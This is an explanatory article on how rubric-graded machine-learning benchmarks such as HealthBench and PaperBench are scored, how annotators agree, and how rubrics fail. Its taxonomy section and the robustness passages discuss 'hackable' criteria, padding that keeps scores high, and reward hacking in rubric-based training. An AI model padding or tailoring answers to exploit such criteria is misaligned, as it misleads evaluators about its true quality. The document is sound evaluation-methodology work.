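# Rubrics, Annotator Expertise and Reporting in Machine-Learning Benchmarks

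## What goes into a graded benchmark score

A machine-learning benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring method that researchers use to compare AI systems. Its makers usually want to measure something they cannot observe directly, such as skill at reasoning or the soundness of medical advice. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) calls this the phenomenon. The tasks stand in for the phenomenon, a metric turns the answers into numbers, and the makers base a claim about the phenomenon on those numbers. GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, is a simple example. Its phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, and an answer counts as right if it matches the key exactly.

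Many benchmarks set tasks that have no answer key, such as writing a research report or code, giving medical advice, or trying to reproduce a published experiment. People, or language models in their place, score this work, often using a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, usually with weights. An annotator is a person who supplies judgment to a benchmark, by writing its materials or by grading. An annotator who scores or ranks outputs is a grader, and a language model that does the same job is a model grader.

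### Why free-form answers need graders

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes scoring a response as deciding whether it belongs to the question's set of correct answers. If the set has one member, a computer can compare two strings of text. Mathematical answers have endless equivalent forms (1/2, 0.5, 50/100), but software can often test for equivalence by rule. Ordinary prose is harder to score because there are too many ways to paraphrase the same point to list them all.

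A multiple-choice test avoids the problem by listing one correct answer among several wrong ones, so only one response can count as right. The model then has to recognize the correct answer but not produce it, and it can sometimes pick it out from the options alone, without the question.

When a free-form question has a short known answer, a grader can compare the response with that reference. This is harder with a long report, because two good reports may share hardly a sentence, and one report may be right in some parts and wrong in others. A rubric breaks the question of whether a report is good into many smaller criteria, but a grader still has to judge whether each one is "met", "partly met" or "not met".

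### One answer, from task to published number

Suppose a research group builds a benchmark of 200 questions about medicines. One task is: "My father is 70 and takes warfarin. Can he take ibuprofen for his knee?" (Warfarin slows blood clotting.) The choice of tasks can introduce sampling error because, as Bean and colleagues point out, a benchmark's items are in effect a sample from a much larger set of possible items. If the group took its 200 questions from whatever exam was at hand, those questions may not represent what patients ask.

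A pharmacist then writes a rubric with three criteria. The model under test answers, "Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people on warfarin, so he should avoid it. Naproxen is a safer choice." A grader who is not a pharmacist scores the answer.

| Criterion | Weight | Grader's verdict | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding | 5 | Met | Met |
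| Recommends a painkiller that is safer with warfarin | 3 | Met | Not met |
| Describes signs of bleeding that need urgent care | 2 | Not met | Not met |
| Score | 10 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The rubric can be flawed before anyone uses it to grade. This one has no criterion about stopping warfarin, so an answer that told the father to stop taking it without asking his doctor would lose no points. A rubric can also have ambiguous wording or other defects.

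Errors in the grader's verdicts also affect the score. In one case, the grader marked the criterion as met because the answer named naproxen instead of ibuprofen, although both drugs belong to the same class and carry the same kind of risk.

Next comes the weighted sum. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, write a rubric as a set of pairs, each with a criterion c and a weight w, where a negative weight can penalize unwanted behavior. If all weights are positive and each verdict v is 1 for met and 0 for not met, then:

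score = (sum of w × v) / (sum of w) = (5 + 3 + 0) / 10 = 0.80

The score would be 0.50 with the correct verdict on naproxen. The error specific to this step is a bad choice of weights, since they determine how much each failure lowers the score. Under this rubric, an answer that gives only the bleeding warning scores 0.50, the same as an answer that omits the warning but meets the other two criteria.

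The group averages the 200 task scores and gets, say, 0.62. The naproxen mistake added 0.30 to one task's score and so 0.0015 to the average, which rounding removes. Occasional mistakes also tend to cancel out, because some graders are too generous and others too harsh, but mistakes that the graders share do not. If they scored 40 of the 200 tasks 0.30 too high, the average would be 0.06 too high and the correct figure would be 0.56.

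The average score also has a sampling error. If the scores on the 200 tasks have a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error of the average is 0.25 / √200, or about 0.018, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.585 to 0.655 around an average of 0.62. If the questions were drawn at random, this interval accounts for variation in which questions were drawn, but not for errors that graders share, such as a false belief about naproxen.

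Finally, the group publishes "62%", meaning that the average answer earned 62% of the available weight. Readers may mistake this for the share of answers that were right, but it is possible that no answer met every criterion. The score also depends on the evaluation set-up, meaning the prompts, tools, number of attempts and software with which the group ran the model. If the paper omits these, another team that gets a different score cannot tell whether the difference comes from the model or the set-up.

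*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) applies the same chain to much larger pieces of work. An AI agent receives a machine-learning paper and has to write code that reproduces its results. The team runs the code on a fresh machine and scores the outcome against a tree-shaped rubric. The top of the tree is a broad requirement, such as reproducing the paper's core contributions, and the requirements below it get narrower, down to single pass-or-fail criteria that an expert could check in less than 15 minutes. The score for each requirement above that level is the weighted average of the scores directly beneath it, and the score at the top of the tree is the score for the paper.

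The headline score in Starace and colleagues' benchmark is the plain average of the scores on 20 papers. A paper whose rubric has 94 requirements therefore counts as much as one whose rubric has 2,551, and one wrong verdict will usually change the score far more when it falls in the shorter rubric. Grading an attempt by hand can take an expert tens of hours, so they use a model grader and check it against human verdicts on a small set of attempts.

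### The jobs annotators do

Papers often describe a benchmark's annotators only as "experts". The word can cover several jobs, and skill at one is weak evidence of skill at the others.

- Writing tasks calls for knowledge of what comes up in practice. A pharmacist at a shop counter may know better than a professor of pharmacology what patients ask.
- Writing answer keys calls for the correct answer, including on points where textbooks disagree or have gone out of date.
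- Writing rubrics calls for that knowledge and for some skill in drafting. The writer has to foresee good answers unlike their own, and word each criterion so that a stranger will read it as intended.
- Grading calls for the ability to recognize a correct point in unfamiliar words and to catch a wrong one that sounds right. The grader also has to hold to the same standard over hundreds of answers.
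- Serving as the human baseline means doing the tasks, so that the model's score has a human score beside it. These people need to be good at the work itself, and they need to belong to the group that the paper names. A baseline from pharmacy students is not a baseline from pharmacists.

PaperBench gave these jobs to different people. For each paper, one of its original authors helped write the rubric. Human experts graded the attempts used to check the model grader, and eight people who had or were pursuing a doctorate in machine learning supplied the baseline.

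*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers professional tasks in 44 occupations. The professionals who wrote the tasks also produced the work that serves as the human baseline. Other professionals from the same occupation then ranked human and model work without being told which was which. The main metric is how often graders prefer the model's work to the human's, so the graders' own judgment of quality largely takes the place of a rubric. Checking an annotator's credentials therefore helps only if they are relevant to the work the annotator is asked to do.

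### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result. For human judgments, Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, recommend testing reproducibility by giving different people the same instructions and having them work independently on the same material. The resulting data should match within a tolerable margin. For a rubric, the test is whether another set of graders would have reached the same verdicts.

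A score is valid if it measures what the benchmark's makers say it measures. Bean and colleagues define construct validity as how strongly a benchmark score supports claims about the phenomenon being measured. It includes content validity, which is whether the tasks represent all the important aspects of the phenomenon, and predictive validity, which is whether scores predict later performance.

*Agreement as a window to the process of corpus annotation* (Artstein, 2012) illustrates reliability with two thermometers. Repeated readings vary by ±0.1°C on a mercury thermometer and by ±0.4°C on an infrared one, so the mercury thermometer is more reliable. If its scale were printed two degrees too high, it would still give nearly the same reading every time, but the readings would all be wrong.

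Graders can make the same mistake as each other. Suppose two graders, neither of them a pharmacist, judge 100 answers on the criterion about a safer painkiller. Both pass every answer that names a drug other than ibuprofen and fail the rest. They agree on all 100 answers, so any agreement statistic would be at its maximum, but every answer that recommends naproxen has the wrong verdict. Adding another grader with the same gap in knowledge would only make the verdicts look more reliable.

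Agreement still matters, because if two graders give opposite verdicts on a criterion that has a correct answer, one of them must be wrong. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL*, treat reliability as a prerequisite for showing validity, and Aich and colleagues call it necessary but not sufficient. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, found a gap between reliability and validity among model graders too. On a set of news summaries, rewriting disputed parts of the rubric raised five model graders' agreement with one another but did not detectably change their agreement with experts.

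### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of answers on which two graders give the same verdict. Suppose graders A and B judge the same 100 answers as pass or fail. Both pass 70 and both fail 10. Of the other 20, A alone passes 10 and B alone passes 10. Raw agreement is (70 + 10) / 100 = 0.80.

That sounds high, but both graders pass most answers, and two people who do so will often agree by luck. Each of them passed 80 answers and failed 20. If each had handed out verdicts at random in those proportions, both would pass an answer with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both would fail it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.68. Cohen's kappa takes the agreement above chance as a share of the most that was possible:

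kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. The low value here makes sense because the graders agreed on only 10 of the 30 answers that at least one of them failed.

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines alpha as 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. Observed disagreement in this case is 0.20. Expected disagreement is the probability that two verdicts drawn at random from the pool of all 200 (160 passes and 40 fails) differ, which is 2 × 160 × 40 / (200 × 199), or about 0.322. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.20 / 0.322, which is 0.378 when calculated with unrounded figures.

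Kappa and alpha are nearly equal here. They differ more when one grader is stricter than the other, because kappa uses each grader's own pass rate and alpha uses the pooled rate. The table compares the worked case with two variations. All three have 20 disagreements in 100 answers.

| Case | Both pass | Both fail | Only A passes | Only B passes | Raw agreement | Kappa | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
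| Worked case | 70 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.375 | 0.378 |
| B stricter than A | 70 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.412 | 0.378 |
| Half the answers pass | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.600 | 0.602 |

When B is stricter, A passes 90 answers and B passes 70, so the published pass rate would depend heavily on who did the grading. Yet kappa is higher than in the worked case. Hayes and Krippendorff object to kappa for this reason, since a systematic difference between graders is itself a form of unreliability. In the worked case, each grader passes 80 answers, so a paper would report 80% with either one. Readers couldn't tell from that figure that the two graders disagreed on a fifth of the answers.

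Alpha also has practical advantages over Cohen's kappa, which in its basic form compares two graders who use unordered categories. Alpha works with any number of graders, allows for missing verdicts, and can treat "met" against "not met" as a larger disagreement than "met" against "partly met".

The level of agreement needed depends on the stakes of the result. Social scientists commonly rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8. *EnterpriseVal* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) describes a protocol for testing AI systems inside companies. At least two graders score each task without knowing whether a person or a model produced the work, and a third settles disagreements. If kappa falls below 0.6, the protocol calls for revising the rubric and grading again. Under that rule, the rubric in the worked case would need revision, while the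 case in which half the answers pass would narrowly meet the threshold with the same number of disagreements.

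## How a scoring rubric can fail

A low kappa shows that graders disagreed, but not why. The graders may have been careless, or the rubric may have been unclear. A rubric can also fail even when graders agree on every verdict, for example if it has no criterion for the most important part of the task.

### Choices in building a rubric

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, sorts rubrics by how finely they divide the judgment. With a holistic rubric, the grader gives one overall verdict, such as 7 out of 10 for the answer about warfarin and ibuprofen. With an analytic rubric, the grader rates several qualities separately, perhaps 4 out of 5 for accuracy and 2 out of 5 for completeness. An atomic rubric is a list of yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the answer warns about bleeding.

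A grader giving a holistic verdict can consider anything they notice, including an error nobody foresaw, but two graders may give a 7 for different reasons. Atomic criteria make the reasons visible, but a grader who follows them strictly cannot deduct points for a problem not on the list. A graded scale preserves more information than a yes-or-no verdict, but each step needs a description, or graders will draw the line between a 3 and a 4 in different places.

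Most atomic rubrics also have weights, and some have penalties. In *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,100 tasks in law and finance, experts first chose one of six importance levels for each criterion and then a whole-number weight within that level. The levels run from "critically important" (8 to 10 points) down to "critically detrimental" (−8 to −10). A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault, so graders have to remember that "met" is a bad result. For example, one criterion takes points off for discussing section 355 of the US tax code in an answer where it is irrelevant.

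### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations in which the user is a layperson or a health professional. The model under test writes the next reply. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, and a model grader usually applies it. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), who work for a company that tested its own medical assistant on the benchmark, describe the design in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points and belongs to one of five categories: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality or instruction following. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean of 11.45 criteria per question.

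The score for one answer is:

score = (sum of points for all criteria met) / (sum of the positive points available)

In one conversation, a clinician asks about a patient with hemophilia whose joint bleed will not stop and whose blood pressure is falling. Ravichandran and colleagues give these verdicts on their assistant's answer:

| Criterion | Points | Verdict | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
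| Tells the user to call for help within the first one or two sentences | +10 | Not met | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | Met | −10 |
| Mentions giving fluids to support blood pressure | +7 | Met | +7 |
| Recommends clotting factor and gives a specific dose | +8 | Not met | 0 |
| Total | 25 available | | −3 |

The score is −3 / 25, or −0.12. Together, the first two criteria give 10 points for an early call for help, none for a late one, and −10 for leaving it out, so an answer that omits the call falls 20 points behind one that opens with it. The physician may have wanted that gap in an emergency, or the rubric may count the same omission twice.

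A rubric that allows negative scores needs a rule for handling them. In the scoring procedure that Ravichandran and colleagues print, any answer that scores below 0 gets 0. Akyürek and colleagues, who say that they follow HealthBench's method, average the scores and then apply the minimum of 0 only to the average. For two answers that score −0.12 and 0.60, the first procedure gives an average of 0.30 and the second gives 0.24.

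A floor at 0 can also hide differences between weak models. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) tested training methods on models with 7 or 14 billion parameters. Almost every method scored 0 on HealthBench's "Hard" subset of 1,000 conversations, so the researchers added a second measure without the floor.

Scoring formulas can also differ in how they treat penalties. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts an avoided penalty as points earned and adds the size of the penalties to the points available. In the hemophilia case, an answer that mentions emergency help only at the end and meets no other criterion scores 0 / 25 under HealthBench's formula but 10 / 35, or 0.29, under the paper's. Scores from the two formulas are not comparable, even when the criteria and verdicts are identical.

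### PaperBench

PaperBench has far longer rubrics. It has one for each of 20 papers, structured as a tree, and together the trees end in 8,316 criteria. Two research engineers drafted each rubric, colleagues reviewed it, and one of the paper's authors then corrected it and cleared up ambiguities in the paper. This took several weeks per paper. Starace and colleagues approached 42 authors to find 20 who would take part.

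There are three types of criteria. A code development criterion is met if the agent's code appears to implement something correctly, an execution criterion if the code ran, and a result match criterion if the output agrees with a finding in the paper. The 20 papers have 3,674 code development criteria, 4,076 execution criteria and 566 result match criteria in total.

Starace and colleagues point out that a rubric could consist of result criteria alone, since replication means matching the results. They added the other two types so that an agent could earn credit for partial progress. Fewer than 7% of the criteria test whether the results match, though their share of the score depends on the weights and may be larger or smaller. A score of 20% does not mean that the agent reproduced a fifth of the paper's findings, and it may have reproduced none.

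The weights multiply down the tree. Suppose one contribution carries a third of the weight at the top level, one experiment carries half the weight within that contribution, and one result carries a quarter of the weight within that experiment. The result counts for 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/4, or about 4% of the score. The rubric's writers set each weight by comparing a requirement with those beside it, so they never choose the 4% directly.

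The tree also leaves out most of the dependencies between criteria. Later requirements often build on earlier ones, so a single early bug can make the work fail many later criteria. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that many other versions of their rubrics would be "no less valid", and a different version could give the same work a different score.

### Nine failure modes

*RIFT* ("rubric failure mode taxonomy"), by Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026) at the data company Snorkel AI, lists eight failure modes for rubrics. The latest version of the paper, the *Hitchhikers Guide* by Aich and colleagues, lists nine. It treats "misaligned" and "rigid" as separate modes, adds miscalibrated weighting, and drops a mode for rubrics that give similar scores to answers of very different quality.

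Three experts developed the list from 85 rubrics, some written by people and some by models. They first wrote free-form criticisms of each rubric. GPT-5.2 grouped these into candidate categories, and the experts revised them over four rounds, until they found no new kinds of problems in new rubrics. Most of the examples below are adapted from the paper.

| Failure mode | What is wrong | Task | Flawed rubric |
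|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | Words of praise with no standard behind them | Summarize a study | 10 points if the summary is clear and detailed enough |
| Ungrounded verification | A fact to check, but no answer key, source or procedure | Add up 30 invoices | 10 points if the totals are correct, with no list of correct totals |
| Non-atomic | Several requirements in one criterion, with no partial credit | Summarize an article | 10 points if the summary is clear, accurate, complete, concise and engaging |
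| Missing criteria | No criterion for something the task requires | Write a 200-word email with a subject line | Points for tone and grammar only |
| Rigid | A narrower requirement than the task sets | Write Python code to read a data file | Points only if the code uses one particular library |
| Redundant | One quality scored more than once | Write an essay | Separate points for clear writing, clear prose and ease of reading |
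| Hackable | Full marks available for padding | Make a recommendation | 5 points for ten advantages and 5 for ten disadvantages, relevant or not |
| Misaligned | A goal that the task did not set | Write a haiku about winter | Points for five academic citations |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Minor criteria that outweigh the main one | Write a memo recommending whether to freeze a project | 15 points for the filename, a statistic and headings, and 1 point for the right recommendation |

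Aich and colleagues class subjective, ungrounded and non-atomic criteria as reliability failures because they lead graders to different verdicts, so agreement statistics can help expose them. The other six are failures of content validity, which agreement statistics can miss. The warfarin rubric lacked content validity because it had no criterion about stopping the drug.

Whether a criterion is defective can depend on what its writer meant, as with criteria that bundle several items. Suppose a criterion is worth 6 points and lists three pieces of advice. If the wording is "at least one of the following", an answer with one piece of advice earns all 6 points. If the wording is "all of the following", an answer with two pieces earns nothing. Splitting the criterion into three worth 2 points each would give the first answer 2 points and the second 4.

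Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, split criteria this way in HealthBench Professional, a later benchmark built from clinicians' conversations with AI. When the same grader scored the same answers again, scores on the affected conversations moved by up to 15.9 percentage points. They recommend separate criteria but note that the original wording may have been intentional. If a patient needs only one safe painkiller, an answer that names one deserves full credit, and splitting the criterion would make the rubric worse.

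### Measuring whether the weights make sense

Aich and colleagues use two measures to check weights. The content validity ratio (CVR), which the psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed in 1975, is based on a panel whose members each say whether a criterion is essential to the task. If the panel has N members and n of them call the criterion essential, then:

CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

The content validity ratio (CVR) is 1 if everyone calls the criterion essential, 0 if exactly half do, and −1 if nobody does. Aich and colleagues treat a criterion as core if its CVR is above 0.

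Failure score retention (FSR) is the share of the score that an answer keeps if it fails a core criterion and meets all the others:

FSR = (total weight − weight of the failed core criterion) / total weight

For example, a task might ask for a short memo on how much tax a client owes. Five tax advisers rate four criteria. All five call the correct tax figure essential, so its CVR is (5 − 2.5) / 2.5 = 1. Two call the cited rule essential, so its CVR is −0.2, and none calls layout or tone essential. The correct figure is the only core criterion. The table compares two sets of weights.

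| | CVR | First weights | Second weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tax figure | 1.0 | 2 | 5 |
| Cites the rule | −0.2 | 2 | 3 |
| Layout | −1.0 | 3 | 1 |
| Tone | −1.0 | 3 | 1 |
| Score for a memo with a wrong figure and everything else right | | 80% | 50% |
| Score for a memo with the right figure and rule but poor layout and tone | | 40% | 80% |

With the first weights, FSR is (10 − 2) / 10, so a memo with the wrong figure still gets 80% of the score and ranks above an untidy memo with the right figure. With the second weights, FSR falls to 50% and the untidy memo ranks higher.

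Half marks may still be too generous for a memo that would lead the client to pay the wrong amount. A weighted sum lets other criteria partly make up for a failure on the core criterion, unless the core criterion carries all the weight. Some rubrics therefore use a gate, which caps the score or sets it to 0 when an answer fails a vital criterion. Aich and colleagues did not study gates or penalties.

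In a long rubric, a high FSR does not necessarily mean that the weights are wrong. FSR averaged 0.95 across the 60 human-written rubrics that Aich and colleagues examined, but a rubric with 20 equally weighted core criteria has an FSR of 0.95 for each of them. The measure is most informative when one requirement decides whether the answer is usable.

### Can the measures diagnose a defect?

The 60 rubrics came from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, and Terminal-Bench, in which AI agents carry out tasks on a computer's command line. Aich and colleagues introduced 720 defects into them, covering every failure mode except miscalibrated weighting, which they tested separately. For missing criteria, they deleted some of the originals. For most other modes, a language model rewrote selected criteria. To make a criterion hackable, for example, the model replaced the real requirement with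 something easy to inflate, such as a keyword or a minimum length. In the main comparison, they damaged about half of the criteria in each rubric.

A simple statistical classifier used 17 measurements of each rubric, including the average CVR, the number of criteria and how relevant the criteria were to the task. It named the right failure mode in 75.0% of cases on tasks that were not in its training data. Guessing among the eight modes would be right 12.5% of the time. A language model asked to name the failure mode directly was right in 56.7% of cases.

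The comparison favors the classifier because it used the change in each measurement between the clean and damaged rubrics, while the language model saw only the damaged rubric. Someone checking a new benchmark has no clean original, so the 75.0% does not indicate how often the method would find the right fault in practice. Each damaged rubric in this test also had only one type of fault, but real rubrics can have several faults at once.

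Hackable criteria caused the largest fall in average CVR, while ungrounded criteria had almost no measurable effect. Merging criteria made the rubric look better on average relevance, because a merged criterion covers more of the task and so seems more relevant than either of the criteria it replaced. Selecting rubrics for high average relevance will therefore tend to favor merged criteria.

In a separate test on 35 tasks, Aich and colleagues moved weight from the core criteria to the others without changing the wording. In the most extreme version, the core criteria's share of the weight fell from 72% to 8%. Sixteen of the 17 measurements did not change, because they depend only on the text of the criteria. A review of only a rubric's wording would also miss the problem.

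### Do experts put the weight in the wrong place?

Aich and colleagues also looked for badly placed weights in the original rubrics. They compared the weight that the human writers gave each criterion with its CVR. In 12 of the 60 rubrics, every criterion had the same CVR, so there was no order to compare. In the other 48, more essential criteria tended to have higher weights, but the average correlation was only about 0.2. In 10 of those 48, the correlation was negative, meaning that less essential criteria tended to have higher weights.

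The "expert panel" behind these CVRs was GPT-5.5, which rated each criterion under five personas. A language model had generated the personas, each with a one-line profile, from the task description. For a review of ambulance records, the five included a medical director, a cardiologist and a document auditor.

In 10 rubrics, then, a language model's ratings conflicted with the human writers' view of which criteria matter most. The writers may have been wrong, or they may have known something about the job that the ratings did not reflect. Five personas are also much weaker evidence than five people, because a systematic error in GPT-5.5 can affect all five ratings. With five raters, the CVR can take only six values and one changed rating moves it by 0.4, so one or two doubtful ratings could easily produce a small negative correlation.

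Aich and colleagues repeated part of their study with three other models in place of GPT-5.5. Those models also rated the hackable, rigid and misaligned criteria as far less essential than the originals. This is good evidence that the result for deliberately damaged criteria does not depend on one model. Settling whether the experts' weights were wrong would still take ratings from people who do the work and have not seen the weights.

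### How common are these defects?

Dixit and Hosseini used language models to look for the eight original failure modes in HealthBench Professional, which has 525 conversations and 1,135 physician-written criteria. GPT-5.4 flagged 29.6% of the criteria as non-atomic and 65.4% as misaligned or rigid, but these rates depend heavily on the model. Across five model judges, the rate for non-atomic criteria ranged from 11.4% to 29.6%, and the rate for hackable rubrics from 1.6% to 41.9%.

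The models often disagreed about which criteria were flawed. The average kappa between pairs of models was between 0.08 and 0.30, depending on the failure mode. The same models agreed much more when they graded answers against the criteria, with kappa between 0.74 and 0.88.

Human annotators seem to agree with each other more than the models do. In the first version of the taxonomy, three people who labeled rubrics independently reached an average kappa of 0.64. Nobody has labeled HealthBench Professional this way, so its true rate of defects is unknown. By majority vote, the five models judged 11.3% of its criteria to be non-atomic and 89.1% of its conversations to lack a criterion for something the user's request implies. The second figure is high enough to be worth checking by another method.

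### Testing a rubric with damaged answers

One way to test a rubric is to make answers worse on purpose and score them again with the same rubric. If the score does not fall, either the grader missed the damage or the rubric has no criterion that covers it.

Sharma, Kenstler and Liu (2026), in *RubricRobustness*, did this with HealthBench and WildBench, a benchmark of general user requests. They reversed the meaning of sentences, deleted sentences at random, or added irrelevant ones, and increased the share of altered sentences step by step. Reversing the meaning lowered scores sharply, with a slope of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. Adding irrelevant sentences had much less effect, and often more than 35% of the sentences had to be changed to lower the score by 25%.

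Padding has little effect on scores under these rubrics because an answer that meets a criterion still meets it with three irrelevant paragraphs attached. It loses points only if the rubric penalizes irrelevance. A patient would find the padded answer harder to use, but adding material is unlikely to lower a model's score and may raise it if the extra sentences happen to meet another criterion.

There is some evidence that this matters little in practice. In *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation*, the correlation between an answer's length and its HealthBench score stayed between −0.08 and 0.08. However, the methods compared produced answers of fairly similar average length, from about 1,150 to 1,700 characters, so the result is weak evidence about much longer answers.

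Farrow and colleagues tested a single serious error in an otherwise unchanged answer, which is closer to a real medical mistake than reversing many sentences. They listed 13 error types, including wrong doses, missed drug interactions and invented studies. They then had another model insert one error at a time into answers that OpenAI's o3 model had given to 500 HealthBench questions. Twelve reviewers, most of them doctors or medical students, checked a sample of 117 pairs of original and altered answers. In 80.3% of the reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or the treatment.

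The original and damaged answers were then graded the same way. The main result is the share of pairs in which the original scored higher, with each tie counted as half. This share would be 1 if the original always scored higher and 0.5 if the rubric did not distinguish between the two. HealthBench got 0.599, about what it would get if the original won 35% of the pairs, tied in 50% and lost in 15%. Ties were the most common outcome. HealthBench Professional, which has only about two criteria per question, scored barely above chance.

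Errors in doses and numerical thresholds were among those the rubrics caught least often, although the reviewers agreed that such errors could change treatment. In one example, a dose a hundred times too high did not change the score. A physician writing a rubric can foresee that an answer might fail to send someone to hospital, but it is much harder to foresee every number an answer might get wrong.

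The grader may have caused some of the ties, but ties were also the most common result with two other model graders. A separate experiment suggests that the rubric also contributed. Farrow and colleagues used detailed, machine-written rubrics to score known right and wrong answers to medical questions. When they removed every criterion that checked a specific fact, the share of tied scores on the hardest questions rose from 3.6% to 39%.

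These results support the suspicion that many medical rubrics lack important criteria, and they do not rely on a model's opinion of the rubric. However, the errors were planted, so they may differ from the errors that models make unprompted, and nobody had confirmed that the original answers were error-free.

Ordinary quality checks are unlikely to find a missing criterion. For *PRBench*, an independent expert marked each criterion as valid or not, and the experts agreed on 93.9% of them. That is reassuring about the criteria in the rubrics, but the reviewers had no item to mark when the writer had left a criterion out.

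Farrow and colleagues tried two remedies. They first added a criterion for each type of error, which caught 90.6% of invented evidence and 61.8% of treatment errors. But the grader also flagged real studies as invented, especially those published after its training data ended. They then had a model split each answer into claims and search for evidence on each one. Among tied pairs, this check extracted the planted error as a claim 88.7% of the time and marked it as unsupported in 87.5% of those cases. It also marked at least one claim as unsupported in 55.3% of the original answers. Some of those claims may have been real mistakes by o3, and a clinician would have to separate them from the false alarms.

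## How much scores change when the rubric changes

Even a rubric with none of these defects is only one of many valid rubrics for its task. Two pharmacists writing rubrics for the warfarin question might both ask for a warning about bleeding, while only one also asks for the signs of bleeding. Measuring how much such choices change a score requires at least two rubrics for the same task, but HealthBench, PaperBench and PRBench have only one per task.

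### Three people write rubrics for the same case

*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 615 questions from 238 business-school cases. Each case describes a company's situation, and the questions ask for an analysis or a recommendation. An automated pipeline turned the instructor's solution into a list of equally weighted yes-or-no criteria.

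To check the pipeline, three annotators with experience grading business cases wrote their own rubrics. They read the case and the instructor's solution and wrote at least three criteria before seeing a model's answer. Each annotator then marked the answer against their own criteria before seeing the automated rubric or its score.

All three annotators completed the same ten assignments. Their rubrics had 10.7 criteria on average, and two rubrics for the same question differed in length by 3.6 criteria on average. This figure compares only length, so two ten-criterion rubrics would have a difference of zero even if they had no criteria in common.

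Each of the ten answers received three scores, which makes 30 pairs of scores for the same answer. The two scores differed by no more than ten percentage points in only 14 of those pairs (46.7%). On one answer, the annotators' scores ranged from 0% to 100%.

Each annotator graded with their own rubric, so these differences reflect their different criteria and may also reflect how strictly each judged the answer. Having each annotator also grade with the other two rubrics would have separated these effects. Ten answers are also too few to show how often scores diverge as far as 0% and 100%. All three annotators worked from the same written solution, though, and people writing rubrics without one would have more room to differ.

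The annotators later rated every automated rubric acceptable or mainly acceptable. When they compared each one with their own, they called the two strongly aligned, or different but still valid, in 96% of cases. Expert approval of a rubric is therefore weak evidence about its scores, since the same experts may approve another rubric that gives a very different result.

### New rubrics and repeated grading

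In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues separated the effect of the rubric from the effect of grading. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems in Python software. A proposed fix, called a patch, normally counts as correct if it passes a set of tests, but Gerek and colleagues wanted to score patches without running any tests.

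In this method, an AI agent reads the software as it was before the fix and writes a rubric, typically with about ten criteria weighted from 1 to 3. A second model, GPT-5.4, reads the problem and the patch and marks each criterion as met or not met. The score is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

One experiment used 100 tasks with four patches each. GPT-5.4 first graded every patch five times with the rubrics held fixed. The agent then wrote three rubrics from scratch for each task, and GPT-5.4 graded every patch five times with each one. The standard deviation of scores between rubrics was about four times that between repeated gradings with the same rubric.

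| | Same rubric, graded again | New rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of a patch's score | 0.0200 | 0.0814 |
| Agreement on the order of a task's four patches (Kendall's tau-b, 1 = same order) | 0.960 | 0.732 to 0.750 |
| Tasks with exactly the same order | 63 of 100 (all five gradings) | 33 to 37 of 100 (any two rubrics) |

The three sets of rubrics, old and new, averaged 10.42, 10.47 and 10.44 criteria and divided the weight among four broad categories in almost the same proportions. They differed in which requirements the agent had picked.

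Gerek and colleagues treat a rubric as a sample from all the requirements that a task implies. Grading again with the same rubric checks the same sample again, so it cannot show what a different sample would have found. Suppose that b is the standard deviation between rubrics and w is the standard deviation between gradings with one rubric. If a score is the average over k rubrics, with m gradings for each, then:

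variance of the score = b² / k + w² / (k × m)

More gradings shrink only the second term. Here w is 0.0200. The measured 0.0814 comes from averages of five gradings, so it includes a little grading noise. Removing that noise gives a b of about 0.081. The values in the table are calculated from b and w, and they are approximate because both standard deviations are averages over many tasks.

| Rubrics per task | Gradings with each rubric | Standard deviation of the score |
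|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.083 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.081 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.081 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.037 |

A team that graded a patch five times with one rubric would see scores vary by about 0.02 and calculate a standard error of 0.02 / √5, or 0.009. The real uncertainty would be about nine times as large. Grading the patch once with each of five different rubrics would cut that uncertainty by more than half.

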